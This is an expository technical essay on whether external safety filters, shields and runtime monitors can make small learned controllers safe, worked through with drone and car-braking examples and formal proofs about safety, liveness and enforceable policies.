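# Can External Rules Substitute for Model Capability in Safety-Critical Control?

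## Learned controllers, external rules and the question of substitution

A controller is a device or program that measures the condition of a system and determines what the system does next. Examples include a thermostat and the software that keeps a drone level. Engineers used to write controllers by hand, but they now train many of them from data or by trial and error. The resulting behaviour is encoded in the numerical weights of a neural network, where nobody can easily read it. Training doesn't guarantee how the network will behave in situations missing from its training. Where one mistake can kill someone or wreck something expensive, engineers often surround the trained controller with a simpler layer of rules, written or derived by people, that block or replace dangerous actions before they take effect.

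The learner is the trained component, which may be a network of two thousand weights on a drone's microcontroller or a large language model that handles airline bookings. Large models cost more to train and run, and many do not fit on the hardware they would control. If the rules keep the system safe, a small or mediocre learner may be enough.

### The control loop

Flying a small quadrotor drone involves all the parts of the problem. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained networks to fly these drones to a target point and hold them there. A hundred times a second, the network receives most of the drone's state: position, orientation, speed, rate of rotation and the last commands. It does not receive the motor speeds or the wind. It then outputs an action, which consists of four numbers, one per motor. The drone moves to its next state, and a formula calculates a reward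 for the step. The formula gives 1.5 points per step and subtracts the distance from the target, an orientation error and a penalty for jerky commands. If the drone strays too far, flies too fast or spins too quickly, the episode ends and the formula subtracts 100 points.

Reinforcement learning is training from such scores. The learner tries actions, without instructions on how to fly, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less.

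The penalty discourages failure but does not forbid it. With these numbers, a failure one second ahead counts as a loss of 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 points. An algorithm that maximises an average will accept a small risk of that loss if the gain elsewhere is large enough. A requirement that must hold every time therefore has to be enforced in some other way.

The same loop describes a language-model agent, which acts by calling software tools. The state is the conversation and the records available to it, the action is a call such as "cancel this booking", and the next state is a changed database.

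### Three ways to enforce a rule

An external rule is a constraint that people write or derive and that a safety filter enforces from outside the learner's weights. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the filter as a function that takes the state and the desired action and returns the actual action, as close to the desired one as safety permits. The filter does not depend on how the learner works inside, so the same filter can serve a neural network, a hand-tuned controller or a human pilot.

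If the rule is that the drone must not hit the floor, the filter has to check its speed as well as its height. The 35-gram Crazyflie, one of the drones that Eschmann and colleagues flew, can produce an upward thrust of about 1.75 times its weight, which leaves three quarters of a g for braking. Falling at 3 metres per second, it needs about 60 centimetres to stop, even if the motors respond instantly. If it is still falling at that speed 50 centimetres above the floor, it will crash, although it has not yet broken the rule. So the filter has to act early enough to keep the drone inside the safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure for ever.

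Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods by what happens to a bad action.

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the learner chooses. Suppose a drone is too low to descend, and the learner gives "climb" a probability of 0.2, "hover" 0.3 and "descend" 0.5. The mask deletes "descend" and rescales the other two probabilities, so "climb" gets 0.4 and "hover" 0.6.

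Projection lets the learner propose any action, then replaces a disallowed one with the nearest allowed action. If the learner outputs 40% thrust but avoiding the floor takes at least 70%, the motors get 70%. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the proposal that passes the safety check.

Replacement discards the bad action altogether. The substitute can be a random safe action, but more often it comes from a fallback controller, which is a simple, trusted program. In this case, the fallback controller levels the drone and applies full thrust.

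These methods have different requirements. Masking requires checking every available action before the learner acts. Projection requires a sensible measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the actions are things like "refund" and "cancel". Handing over control requires only a check on the proposed action and a trustworthy fallback controller. Krasowski and colleagues call it the only feasible option when there is too little time to work out the full set of safe actions. Its drawback is that control changes abruptly. Hobbs and colleagues describe "chatter", in which control switches back and forth between the learner and the fallback and wears out the actuators.

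*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews filters that use simulation to decide whether to accept a learned controller's proposed action. In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the learned controller for one short interval and a fallback controller after that. It accepts the proposal if the whole simulated path avoids failure and ends in a state where the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. The paper points out that this tests whether the fallback could keep the system safe, not whether the learned controller could. For example, a drone about to slip sideways past a wall may be safe, but if the fallback can only brake in a straight line and would hit the wall, the filter intervenes. A permissive filter intervenes only when the proposed action would take the system out of the safe set. Many practical filters are stricter, which can reduce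 the learned controller's task performance.

### Where the rules come from

The simplest rules are hand-written checks. For example, an airline may forbid its agent to cancel a trip once the passenger has flown part of it, and a programmer can add that check to the cancellation function in a few lines of code.

Other rules are computed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start with a coarse, finite model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. A specification might require, for instance, that a valve, once open, not close again within three seconds. An algorithm then treats the specification and model as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows, and works out from which states the system can always avoid violating the specification. The result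 is called a shield. In their example of a car heading for a cliff, the shield has to slow the car long before the edge, and the algorithm calculates how early. The engineer only has to specify that the car must not go over the edge and supply a model that represents its braking correctly.

Some filters are learned. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points to neural networks that approximate the safe set when calculating it exactly is infeasible. For language-model agents, developers often have a second language model judge what the first is about to do. These learned filters have their own blind spots. If a small model behaves well because a large one checks its actions, the system still depends on the large model.

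Some "rules" are only requests, because nothing outside the model enforces them. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, describe an airline agent that can wrongly cancel a flight already flown, because the prohibition is only text in its prompt and no code enforces it. A penalty in the reward has the same status, and so does training the learner under a limit on its expected total cost. Oh and colleagues object that such a limit tolerates rare catastrophes as long as the average stays under it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also states that expected-cost limits cannot certify individual actions. The results of putting a rule in a prompt or a reward are therefore evidence about the learner, however rule-like the wording.

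### Capacity and capability

"Small" describes a model's capacity, and "weak" describes its capability. Capacity is the range of functions a model can represent, which its size roughly determines. Capability is what the model can do after training, and it depends on capacity, data, objective and exploration together. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a particle-physics paper, makes a related distinction between representational capacity, which does not depend on the data, and effective capacity, which also depends on the finite data set and the optimisation method.

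The drone's controller is a tiny network, but training it took many larger ones. The network that Eschmann and colleagues put on their aircraft has 2,084 parameters and flew ten different real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The team first trained 1,000 teacher networks, each about 55 times larger and specialized in one simulated drone, and then trained the small network to imitate them all.

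So when a small learner fails on its own, size is one suspect among several.

It may really be too small. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports a substantial loss of performance from shrinking the policy network with everything else fixed, and *KFCPO* (2025), which presents a training method for constrained control, lists insufficient capacity among the causes of severe violations. (A violation is an event in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement.)

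A small network may explore badly. *NFQ2.0* (2025) covers the task of swinging up a pole on a moving cart and balancing it. A network with two layers of 20 units spent about 200 episodes spinning the pole in circles before it learned to balance it. When the same network was first trained on recordings from a successful run, it did about as well as the larger ones. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2025) likewise reports that almost all the algorithms it tested struggled to optimise small networks. A network that is hard to train can fail in the same way as one that cannot represent the solution, so poor performance alone does not show which problem it has.

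A learned controller may lack the right training data. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) finds that a learner can imitate a safe teacher on one task about as easily as an unsafe teacher, but that carrying the behaviour over to new tasks is much harder when the teacher is safe. In *ActSafeGuard* (2026), even robot models trained only on demonstrations that stayed within set limits routinely broke those limits.

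A learned controller may also have the wrong objective. Krasowski and colleagues note that a hand-made reward can overlook details that the learner then exploits, and that a learner can pick up the safety part and ignore the task. More capacity does not fix this, and may only make the controller better at pursuing the wrong objective.

An external rule could help in any of these cases. A mask leaves fewer actions to tell apart, which may make the problem simple enough for a small network. A filter that prevents crashes keeps the episode going, so the learner sees more of the environment. A rule about flown tickets supplies a fact missing from the data, and a hard block stops a forbidden action even when the reward favors it. A report that a small model became safe once it had a rule therefore does not by itself establish that the rule compensated for the model's size.

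### A two-by-two test

An experiment to isolate the effect of capacity would test a small and a large learner on the same task, each with and without the rule. The experimenter must also specify whether the rule applies during training, in operation or both, since it can have different effects in each.

Violations and task performance need separate scores, because a drone that never takes off commits no violations but also completes no task. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) defines a violation attempt as the choice of a prohibited action, a realized violation as a prohibited action that takes effect, and a compliant completion as a finished task with no realized violation. Attempts matter because a working filter, almost by definition, reduces realized violations to zero for both the small and the large learner, so a tie on that measure is not evidence about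 either one.

For task performance, the most informative measure is the interaction, which is the rule's gain for the small learner minus its gain for the large one. Suppose the rule raises compliant completions from 40% to 70% for the small learner and from 80% to 85% for the large one. The interaction is +25 percentage points, so the rule replaces some of what size was providing, but the small learner still finishes 15 points behind. A study should report both the interaction and the remaining gap, so it needs to test large models as well as small ones. Testing a controller that proposes random actions would also help, because it would show how much the rule and the fallback achieve on their own.

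It is hard to change a network's size while holding everything else constant. In *Policy as Data* (2026), doubling the width of a standard network while keeping the usual learning rate often worsened its performance on simulated robots. On a four-legged walking task, the average score fell from 1,855 to 1,260, and a lower learning rate recovered only part of the loss. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in its own comparison, where changing capacity also changed the scale of the learning signals. A fair test would retune training for each condition, or train both sizes on the same recorded data so that differences in exploration could not affect the result.

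Nobody outside the developer can do this with commercial language models. On one of the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues used, 52% of runs with GPT-4o had violations, compared with 20% with GPT-5, but the two models differ in much besides size. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares four models and finds that size does not predict how often they attempt violations that a check on the current state could catch. It adds that a comparison of four such models cannot separate the effects of generation, size and training. Most of the evidence on language models therefore concerns capability and relates only loosely to capacity.

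### Three candidate answers

Rules may substitute for capability, at least where safety is concerned, because the filter is independent of the learner. Hobbs and colleagues write that the safety layer gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that a properly assured filter protects the system whichever controller it has. If so, the small learner with the rule should have no more violations than the large one, and any remaining gap should be in task performance.

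External rules may only move the need for capability elsewhere. Somebody has to know what to forbid, model the system well enough to predict trouble, build sensors that measure the state correctly and write a fallback that works. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe methods do not apply without a model that covers the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. Stating the requirement can be the hard part. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 85% contained no requirement precise enough to verify. The two-by-two test cannot distinguish relocation from substitution because it holds the rule fixed, so a small learner can appear sufficient when its success depends on an expert's excellent rule. To separate the two, an experimenter has to make the rule worse and measure the effect.

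The remaining possibility is that learned controllers and external rules each supply something the other cannot. Alshiekh and colleagues divide driving this way. Rules can cover the lane, the red light and the speed limit, while learning covers how to get somewhere quickly and smoothly, which no list of prohibitions specifies. On this view, the large learner with the rule should be safer than the large learner alone and perform better than the small learner with the rule. Hobbs and colleagues are confident in filters but take a similar view. They intend the safety layer to increase confidence in a system, but say that it does not "provide a substitute for having some level of confidence" in the main controller. That confidence still matters when a guarantee holds for any controller, because the guarantee covers a mathematical model of the machine, and real machines deviate from their models.

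## Proofs that a correct rule makes any learner safe

The claim that a filter can protect a system whatever controller it has is mathematical, and a simple case of it can be proved using the example of a car driving towards a wall.

### A car that has to stop in time

The car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². Ten times a second, a learner proposes an acceleration between −5 m/s² (full braking) and +2 m/s². A car braking at rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop and covers v²/(2b) metres, which here is 4 seconds and 40 metres.

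Suppose an engineer writes the rule "brake fully once the wall is within 30 metres". The car, travelling at 20 m/s, reaches the 30-metre mark without breaking the rule, but a crash is already certain. Braking at 5 m/s² over 30 metres reduces the square of its speed by 2 × 5 × 30 = 300, from 400 to 100, so the car hits the wall at 10 m/s. The same rule would have worked for a car travelling at 17 m/s. The falling drone had the same problem, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

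A correct rule checks where the car will be after the proposed action. If the learner proposes +2 m/s², the car will travel 2.01 metres in the next tenth of a second and reach 20.2 m/s, and from that speed it needs another 40.8 metres to stop. The filter may therefore accept the proposal only if the gap is at least 42.8 metres. Otherwise it brakes. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, derive the general condition for a maximum acceleration A and a time step ε:

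gap ≥ v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)

The first term is the stopping distance, and the second is the extra distance added by one more step of acceleration. That extra distance is 2.8 metres at 20 m/s and 5.6 metres at 40 m/s, so no fixed buffer is large enough for every speed.

The proof that this rule works is by induction over time steps. Let the margin be the gap minus the current stopping distance, and suppose the car starts with a margin of zero or more. At each step, the filter accepts a proposal only if the margin will still be at least zero when the step ends. If it rejects the proposal, the car brakes fully, and the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the margin doesn't change. In both cases the next step also starts with a margin of zero or more, so the gap never falls below the stopping distance and the car never hits the wall.

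This argument holds however the learner chose its proposal, whether it is a well-trained network, a random number generator or a network trained to crash. In Quesel and colleagues' model, the acceleration at each step can take any value within the car's physical limits. They prove safety for all of these values using KeYmaera, a program that constructs and checks such proofs. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn the same inequality into an action mask for reinforcement learning. The learner may always brake, but it may accelerate only in states where the inequality holds.

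The rule is a little stricter than necessary because it assumes the worst-case acceleration even when the learner proposes something milder. With a gap of 42.5 metres, it requires full braking, although a car that coasted for one step would need only 42 metres. A filter that used the learner's proposed acceleration in the formula would let the car coast.

If the obstacle is another moving car, the same reasoning applies with one more assumption. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of driving rules built this way. An introduction to it, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), defines each rule as a condition that the car can check immediately and a response that avoids a collision if it starts while the condition holds. Suppose the car in front is also doing 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s². It will travel at least 25 metres before it stops, so the car behind needs a gap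 of only 17.8 metres instead of 42.8. The original paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), points out that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit. Assuming that it could stop instantly would remove that risk, but then every driver would have to leave enough room to stop as if the car ahead were stationary, and traffic could not flow normally.

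### From one car to any system

Oh and colleagues extend the argument to any system that fits their definitions and add a result about task performance. They define a safety-critical decision process as a decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, with a set of failure states added. The aim is to find the policy (the learner's way of choosing an action in each state) with the highest expected return among those that have zero probability of ever reaching a failure state.

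Oh and colleagues define the safe set, written Ω*, as the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states. A set of states is controlled-invariant if every state in it has some action that keeps the system in the set regardless of chance events. For the car, Ω* is all the states in which the gap is at least v²/2b. They prove that a system that starts outside Ω* has some chance of failing under any policy, so no filter could guarantee safety from there. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in Ω*.

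The definition of a perfect filter comes from *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023). Such a filter always outputs a safe action, and it leaves the proposed action unchanged if that action is already safe. The filtered process is the original process with this filter treated as part of the environment. A learner training in it can press the accelerator at any time, but near the wall the car responds as if the learner had pressed the brake.

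The theorem concerns a learner that trains in the filtered process and then operates behind the same filter. It has three parts.

1. Safe learning. Whatever policies the learner tries during training, the system never leaves Ω*.
2. Convergence. If a learning algorithm converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards, it also converges on the filtered process.
3. Near-optimality. If the learner's policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, then the combination of policy and filter is safe and comes within ε of the best return that any safe policy could achieve in the original process.

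The same induction used for the car proves that learning is safe. The system starts in Ω*, and the filter outputs only actions that keep it in Ω*, so it never leaves.

Convergence follows because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process. The filter always treats a given proposal in a given state the same way, so to the learner it is part of the environment. Any existing convergence proof then applies, as long as its other conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.

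To prove near-optimality, Oh and colleagues compare the equations that define the best achievable return in the original and filtered processes. The original equation takes the maximum over all safe actions, while the filtered one takes it over all actions after the filter has acted on them. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged, so its outputs are exactly the safe actions. The two equations are therefore identical, and because each has only one solution, the best return is the same in both processes. A policy in the filtered process also earns exactly what the policy and filter together earn in the original, so both fall short of the best return by the same amount.

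This last step requires the filter to be permissive as well as safe. A filter that kept the car at least 20 metres from every wall would also prevent crashes, but the car could never park beside a wall, and training could not recover the lost reward. Alshiekh and colleagues had already shown that a shield can enforce its specification during learning, however slowly the learner converges. According to Oh and colleagues, earlier work on filters lacked an optimality result because it did not use the largest safe set.

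The theorem has four assumptions. The first is mostly technical. The states, actions and functions must be well-behaved enough for the integrals to exist, and Ω* must be closed and nonempty. The second is that every training episode starts inside Ω*. The third is that the dynamics and rewards don't change over time and the rewards are bounded. The fourth is that a perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time.

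The requirement that Ω* is not empty rules out some common models. Engineers often model wind as a bell curve, which gives gusts of any strength a nonzero probability. Under that model a drone has no state from which failure has probability zero, so Ω* is empty and the theorem does not apply. To use the theorem, the engineer has to assume a maximum gust, and the guarantee holds only if no gust exceeds it.

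### What a weak learner gains

The theorem guarantees safety for every policy. Its performance bound also holds for every policy, but the strength of that bound depends on ε, which measures how far the learner falls short of optimal in the filtered process. The bound is strong for a learner that is nearly optimal. For a learner that proposes full braking at every step, ε is so large that even a car that never arrives would satisfy the bound, so the theorem guarantees little beyond safety.

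The convergence part of the theorem does not help a small network much. The algorithms it covers include tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate number for every combination of state and action, so it has no capacity limit. A small neural network has to represent all those numbers with a few weights, and it can converge to a poor policy or not converge at all. Under the theorem, then, a rule can replace capability for safety but not for performance.

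However, the filtered process can be much easier than the original one. Suppose the task is to get to the wall as quickly as possible without touching it. The best strategy is to accelerate fully, then brake fully at the last possible moment, and a learner would normally have to work out when that moment is. With the filter from the first example, a learner that proposes full acceleration at every step does almost as well. The filter brakes when necessary, and the car stops less than 1.5 centimetres from the wall in close to the shortest possible time, though the ride would be unpleasant because the filter switches between accelerating and braking. The learner has no braking skill, but it performs well because the best safe path happens to run along the edge of the safe set, where the filter controls the braking.

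Most tasks also require choices that have nothing to do with safety, and the filter cannot make those. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car that had to reach any one of four parking spots. The learner proposed one weighted manoeuvre for each spot. In half of the 100 test scenarios, a wall blocked the manoeuvres with the highest initial weights. A filter that stayed as close as possible to the top-weighted manoeuvre never reached a spot in those 50 scenarios. In the illustrated run, the car stops safely in front of the wall and stays there. Jun and Joa's own filter considers all four manoeuvres, so it could switch to another one, but only because the learner had supplied it. With a two-second planning horizon, this filter reached a spot without a collision in 99 of the 100 scenarios.

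Engineers often add a filter to a learner that has already trained without it. The safety part of Oh and colleagues' theorem still applies in that case, but the near-optimality part does not, because a policy that is good in the original process may be bad in the filtered one. Jun and Joa give a bound for this situation. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states, between what the learner would do and what the filtered system does, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Let M be the largest advantage, meaning the most that any single action can gain or lose relative to the policy's average. Then

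filtered return ≥ original return − √2 · γ · M · √δ / (1 − γ)²

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the bound multiplies M√δ by about 14,000, so it is useful only if the filter hardly changes the learner's actions. If a weak learner keeps proposing unsafe actions, δ will be large and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

Competition makes the problem harder because what is safe for one player depends on the other. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies games between two robots in which a player loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. It defines a player's safe set as the states from which that player can stay safe whatever its opponent does. If both players have perfect filters, a pair of policies in equilibrium in the filtered game (neither player can gain by changing its policy alone) is also in equilibrium in the original game,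 provided both players keep to safe actions. The result does not cover an opponent that is willing to crash. A weak player with such a filter remains safe, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will win any games.

### Building the check

The safe set for a car on a straight road is one inequality. It is harder to write down for most machines, so engineers use one of several methods to construct a check that is safe, if not perfect.

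A control barrier function is a formula h that is zero or positive throughout a chosen safe region and negative outside it. The filter accepts an action only if h does not fall too fast:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, and on the boundary h cannot fall at all. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition everywhere in the region keeps the system there forever.

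The car's margin works as a barrier function. Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/b), where a is the acceleration, so the condition becomes an upper limit on a:

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Take α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s. At a gap of 60 metres, h is 20 and the acceleration limit is zero, so the filter changes a proposed acceleration of +2 m/s² to coasting. At 50 metres the limit is −2.5 m/s², and at 40 metres it is −5 m/s², which is full braking. The car slows smoothly instead of braking hard at the last moment, but the filter intervenes much sooner than the one-step rule, which would still allow full acceleration at 43 metres. With α raised to 10, the two intervene at about the same gap at this speed. A small α makes the ride more comfortable but the filter less permissive, and such a filter is not perfect in Oh and colleagues' sense.

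In systems with several controls, such as steering and throttle, the filter uses projection. This means solving a quadratic program, which computers can do quickly. With a single barrier function, an exact formula gives the solution.

Even when the model is right, the program may have no solution if the rules and the machine's physical limits conflict, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For example, a bus with standing passengers might have a second rule that forbids braking harder than 2 m/s². If the barrier requires braking at 5 m/s², no action satisfies both rules. The car avoids this problem because its barrier function already accounts for the strength of its brakes, so full braking is always acceptable inside the safe region.

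The other failure is that the system stays safe but stops making progress. Chen and colleagues describe filtered systems that settle in the wrong place or loop indefinitely, even though the unfiltered controller would have reached its target from any starting point. For example, if a robot's target is directly behind a pillar, its controller proposes going straight ahead, and the closest safe action may be to stand still. When the safe region has a hole in it, as it does around a pillar, at least one such sticking point is unavoidable. An engineer can at best make it unstable, so that a small nudge gets the robot moving again. Choosing a different controller can reduce the problem, so here too the outcome depends on the quality of the controller, even though the filter guarantees safety.

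Predictive filters don't need a formula for the whole safe region. At each step, the filter uses a model to search for a short plan whose first action is as close as possible to the learner's proposal. The plan must break no constraints and end in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. The filter carries out the first action and then plans again. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, the rest of the old one still works, so safety follows by induction. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the idea to autonomous and assisted racing.

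The length of the plan determines how permissive the filter is. If the plan must end with the car stopped within two seconds, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² cannot exceed 10 m/s, even on an empty road. A longer plan raises that limit but takes longer to compute. The engineer could instead let the plan end in any state with a non-negative margin, but that requires knowing the formula for the margin. In Jun and Joa's parking test, the simulated car could stop within a tenth of a second, which made safety easy to ensure. Even so, with the filter that followed only the top-weighted manoeuvre, the car stalled in the open layout when the plan covered one second and reached a spot every time when it covered two.

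The guarantee also depends on the model used for planning. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from this model can make the filter fail. They add a relaxed version of the search that always has a solution and steers the system back towards safety. *Physical AI* lists further requirements, including a fallback for when the optimisation fails and up-to-date measurements with known error bounds.

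The most direct approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes the largest safe set by working backwards from the failure states to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. Oh and colleagues put its practical limit at about six continuous state variables. The benchmark in their experiments has at least 40, so they used learned filters. Because a learned filter is approximate, it may accept an unsafe action, and the induction then fails at that step. *FAITH* (2026) also trains its filter, and states that its safety result for the ideal filter is not a guarantee for the controller it deploys.

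Simulation can restore part of the guarantee. One version of Oh and colleagues' filter works like model predictive shielding. It uses a learned fallback controller and treats a standstill as the safe end state. As long as the simulation is accurate, a bad fallback controller makes the filter more restrictive but not less safe.

### Rules built into the network

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) proves that a network can obey hard constraints without losing any of its ability to approximate functions that obey them. This matters because a filter that restricts what a learner can do might also restrict what it can represent. A network can satisfy a rule and still be useless, for example by always outputting zero when the rule is "stay below 1".

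HardNet adds a final layer with no trainable weights to an ordinary network. The layer handles constraints of the form

lower(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ upper(x)

where x is the input, y is the output and A(x) is a matrix. It calculates by how much the output breaks each constraint and shifts the output by exactly enough to correct it, without disturbing the constraints that already hold. Barrier functions produce constraints of this form for a large class of machines. For the car, the layer simply takes the smaller of the network's proposal and the current limit on acceleration. Because the layer is a formula, the training algorithm can adjust the network's weights with the correction already in place.

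The theorem builds on universal approximation, the classical result that sufficiently large networks can come as close as desired to any function in a broad class. Min and Azizan show that if a family of networks can do this for a class of functions, then the same networks with the extra layer can do it for every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. The theorem requires that at every input, at least one output satisfies all the constraints and the rows of A(x) are linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than the network has outputs. The inputs must also lie in a closed and bounded region, over which A(x) varies continuously.

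The car example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose the ideal safe controller would output −1, the limit is 0 and the network outputs +2. The layer changes +2 to 0, which is closer to −1. Since the ideal controller never exceeds the limit, reducing the network's output to the limit never moves it further from the ideal output. With several constraints, the correction can increase the error, but only by a bounded factor, so a small enough error stays small after the correction. Min and Azizan prove a similar result for any convex set of allowed outputs, where the layer maps the network's output to the nearest allowed point.

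The result concerns what networks can represent if they are large enough. Min and Azizan show that a network needs a width of only one more than the number of inputs, or the number of outputs if that is larger. For a car with two inputs (gap and speed) and one output, that is three units per layer, but the theorem sets no limit on the number of layers. An engineer cannot use it to predict how well a particular small network will perform or whether training will find good weights. For the single-limit case, the argument about the car shows that the constraint cannot make even a small network a worse approximation of a given safe controller, though the approximation may still be poor.

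Min and Azizan also tested HardNet on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles, with a barrier function for each. A plain network achieved an average cost of 422 but broke the constraints badly. A conventional barrier-function filter, applied to a controller designed without considering the obstacles, had no violations and a cost of 948. HardNet added a trained network to the same controller and enforced the same barrier conditions. The constraints again prevented all violations, and the trained network reduced the cost by 45%, to 519.

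## Proofs of what an external rule cannot supply

The safety theorems for filters only require that something not happen, so they apply equally to a car that never reaches its destination.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions of safety and liveness properties. It treats a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as the set of acceptable runs. In a safety property, such as "the car never touches the wall", every unacceptable run reaches an identifiable moment after which no continuation can make it acceptable. In a liveness property, every finite beginning can be continued into an acceptable run. "The car eventually arrives" meets this definition because a car that has stood still for a year could still arrive.

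Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "park beside the wall without touching it" splits into "never touch the wall" and "eventually stop beside it". To split any property P, let S be the set of runs that never reach a point from which P can no longer be satisfied, and let L be all runs except those in S that fail P. A run in both S and L satisfies P. S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because every beginning of a run has a continuation in L. If some continuation satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If none does, all continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

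Adding a deadline changes the classification. "Arrive within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a car that has not arrived when the ten minutes run out violates it at that moment.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has access only to the steps taken so far. It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, and it can't allow a bad beginning that later steps might correct, because the program might stop before taking them. Schneider proves that these monitors can therefore enforce only safety properties.

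One of his examples is a seller whose only permitted action after a customer pays is to deliver. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the seller can still take the money and then do nothing. An airline's booking agent under the same rule could charge a passenger and then stall without breaking it.

Some requirements can be checked only by comparing runs. Suppose the airline's agent must not reveal whether a particular person is on a flight. The answer "I can't discuss that" reveals nothing if the agent always gives it, but if the agent gives it only about people who are on board, it reveals that they are. A monitor watching one conversation cannot distinguish these cases, so it can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on discussing passengers at all.

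Most filters for learned controllers replace actions instead of halting the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions until the whole series is acceptable and then release it, as a database does with a transaction. It can enforce every safety property that a computer can check, as long as doing nothing is acceptable, and some liveness properties. For example, a rule may require any program that acts to eventually run an audit. The monitor holds back all the program's actions until the program reaches the audit. If it never does, the monitor satisfies the rule by letting none of the program's work take effect.

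The monitor could run the audit itself, because the audit is one known action. But if the good outcome is a landed aircraft, the monitor needs a program that can land it.

A monitor can also rarely hold actions back in physical control, because the effect of an action such as braking depends on its timing. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't hold back actions like this, or an email if the program needs the reply.

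A rule can help a learner reach its goal in one way, by blocking dead ends as well as dangerous actions so that the goal always stays reachable. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) study rules of this kind, called shields, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They prove that a learner behind such a shield eventually reaches the goal with probability one, provided it never stops trying any of the allowed actions. A learner that picks among them at random meets this condition. However, the proof sets no limit on the number of steps, so the shield does not guarantee that an unskilled learner will arrive by a deadline. In a corridor 100 steps long, with the start at a closed end and the goal at the other, a learner that moves forward or back with equal probability needs 10,000 steps on average.

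### The braking rule on a wet road

The safety half of the guarantee depends on what the engineer knew when writing the rule. At 20 m/s, the braking filter derived earlier accepts an acceleration of 2 m/s² if the gap is at least 42.8 metres, assuming the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s². Suppose rain has reduced that to 3 m/s². The learner proposes the acceleration at a gap of 42.8 metres, and the filter accepts it. A tenth of a second later, the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s with 40.8 metres left, and the filter brakes fully from then on. Over that distance, braking reduces the square of the speed by 2 × 3 × 40.8 ≈ 245, from 408 to 163, so the car hits the wall at about 12.8 m/s (46 km/h).

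The last acceleration made little difference. If the filter had braked 42.8 metres from the wall, the car would still have hit it at 12 m/s, because it needs 66.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s on this road.

The proof is valid, but one of its premises is false here. Under full braking, the gap and the calculated stopping distance should shrink by the same amount. On the wet road, when the car is moving at 20 m/s, the gap shrinks 8 metres per second faster than the calculated stopping distance. A program could detect the wet road from this discrepancy, but only after the car started braking, which is too late here. A learner with experience of rain might slow down 80 metres from the wall, and the filter would let it. The filter was supposed to keep the car from crashing whatever the learner did, but here whether it crashes depends on the learner.

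The engineer could assume braking of 3 m/s² from the start, but the filter would then require 70 metres on dry roads as well. If the engineer allowed for ice by assuming 1 m/s², the filter would require 206 metres.

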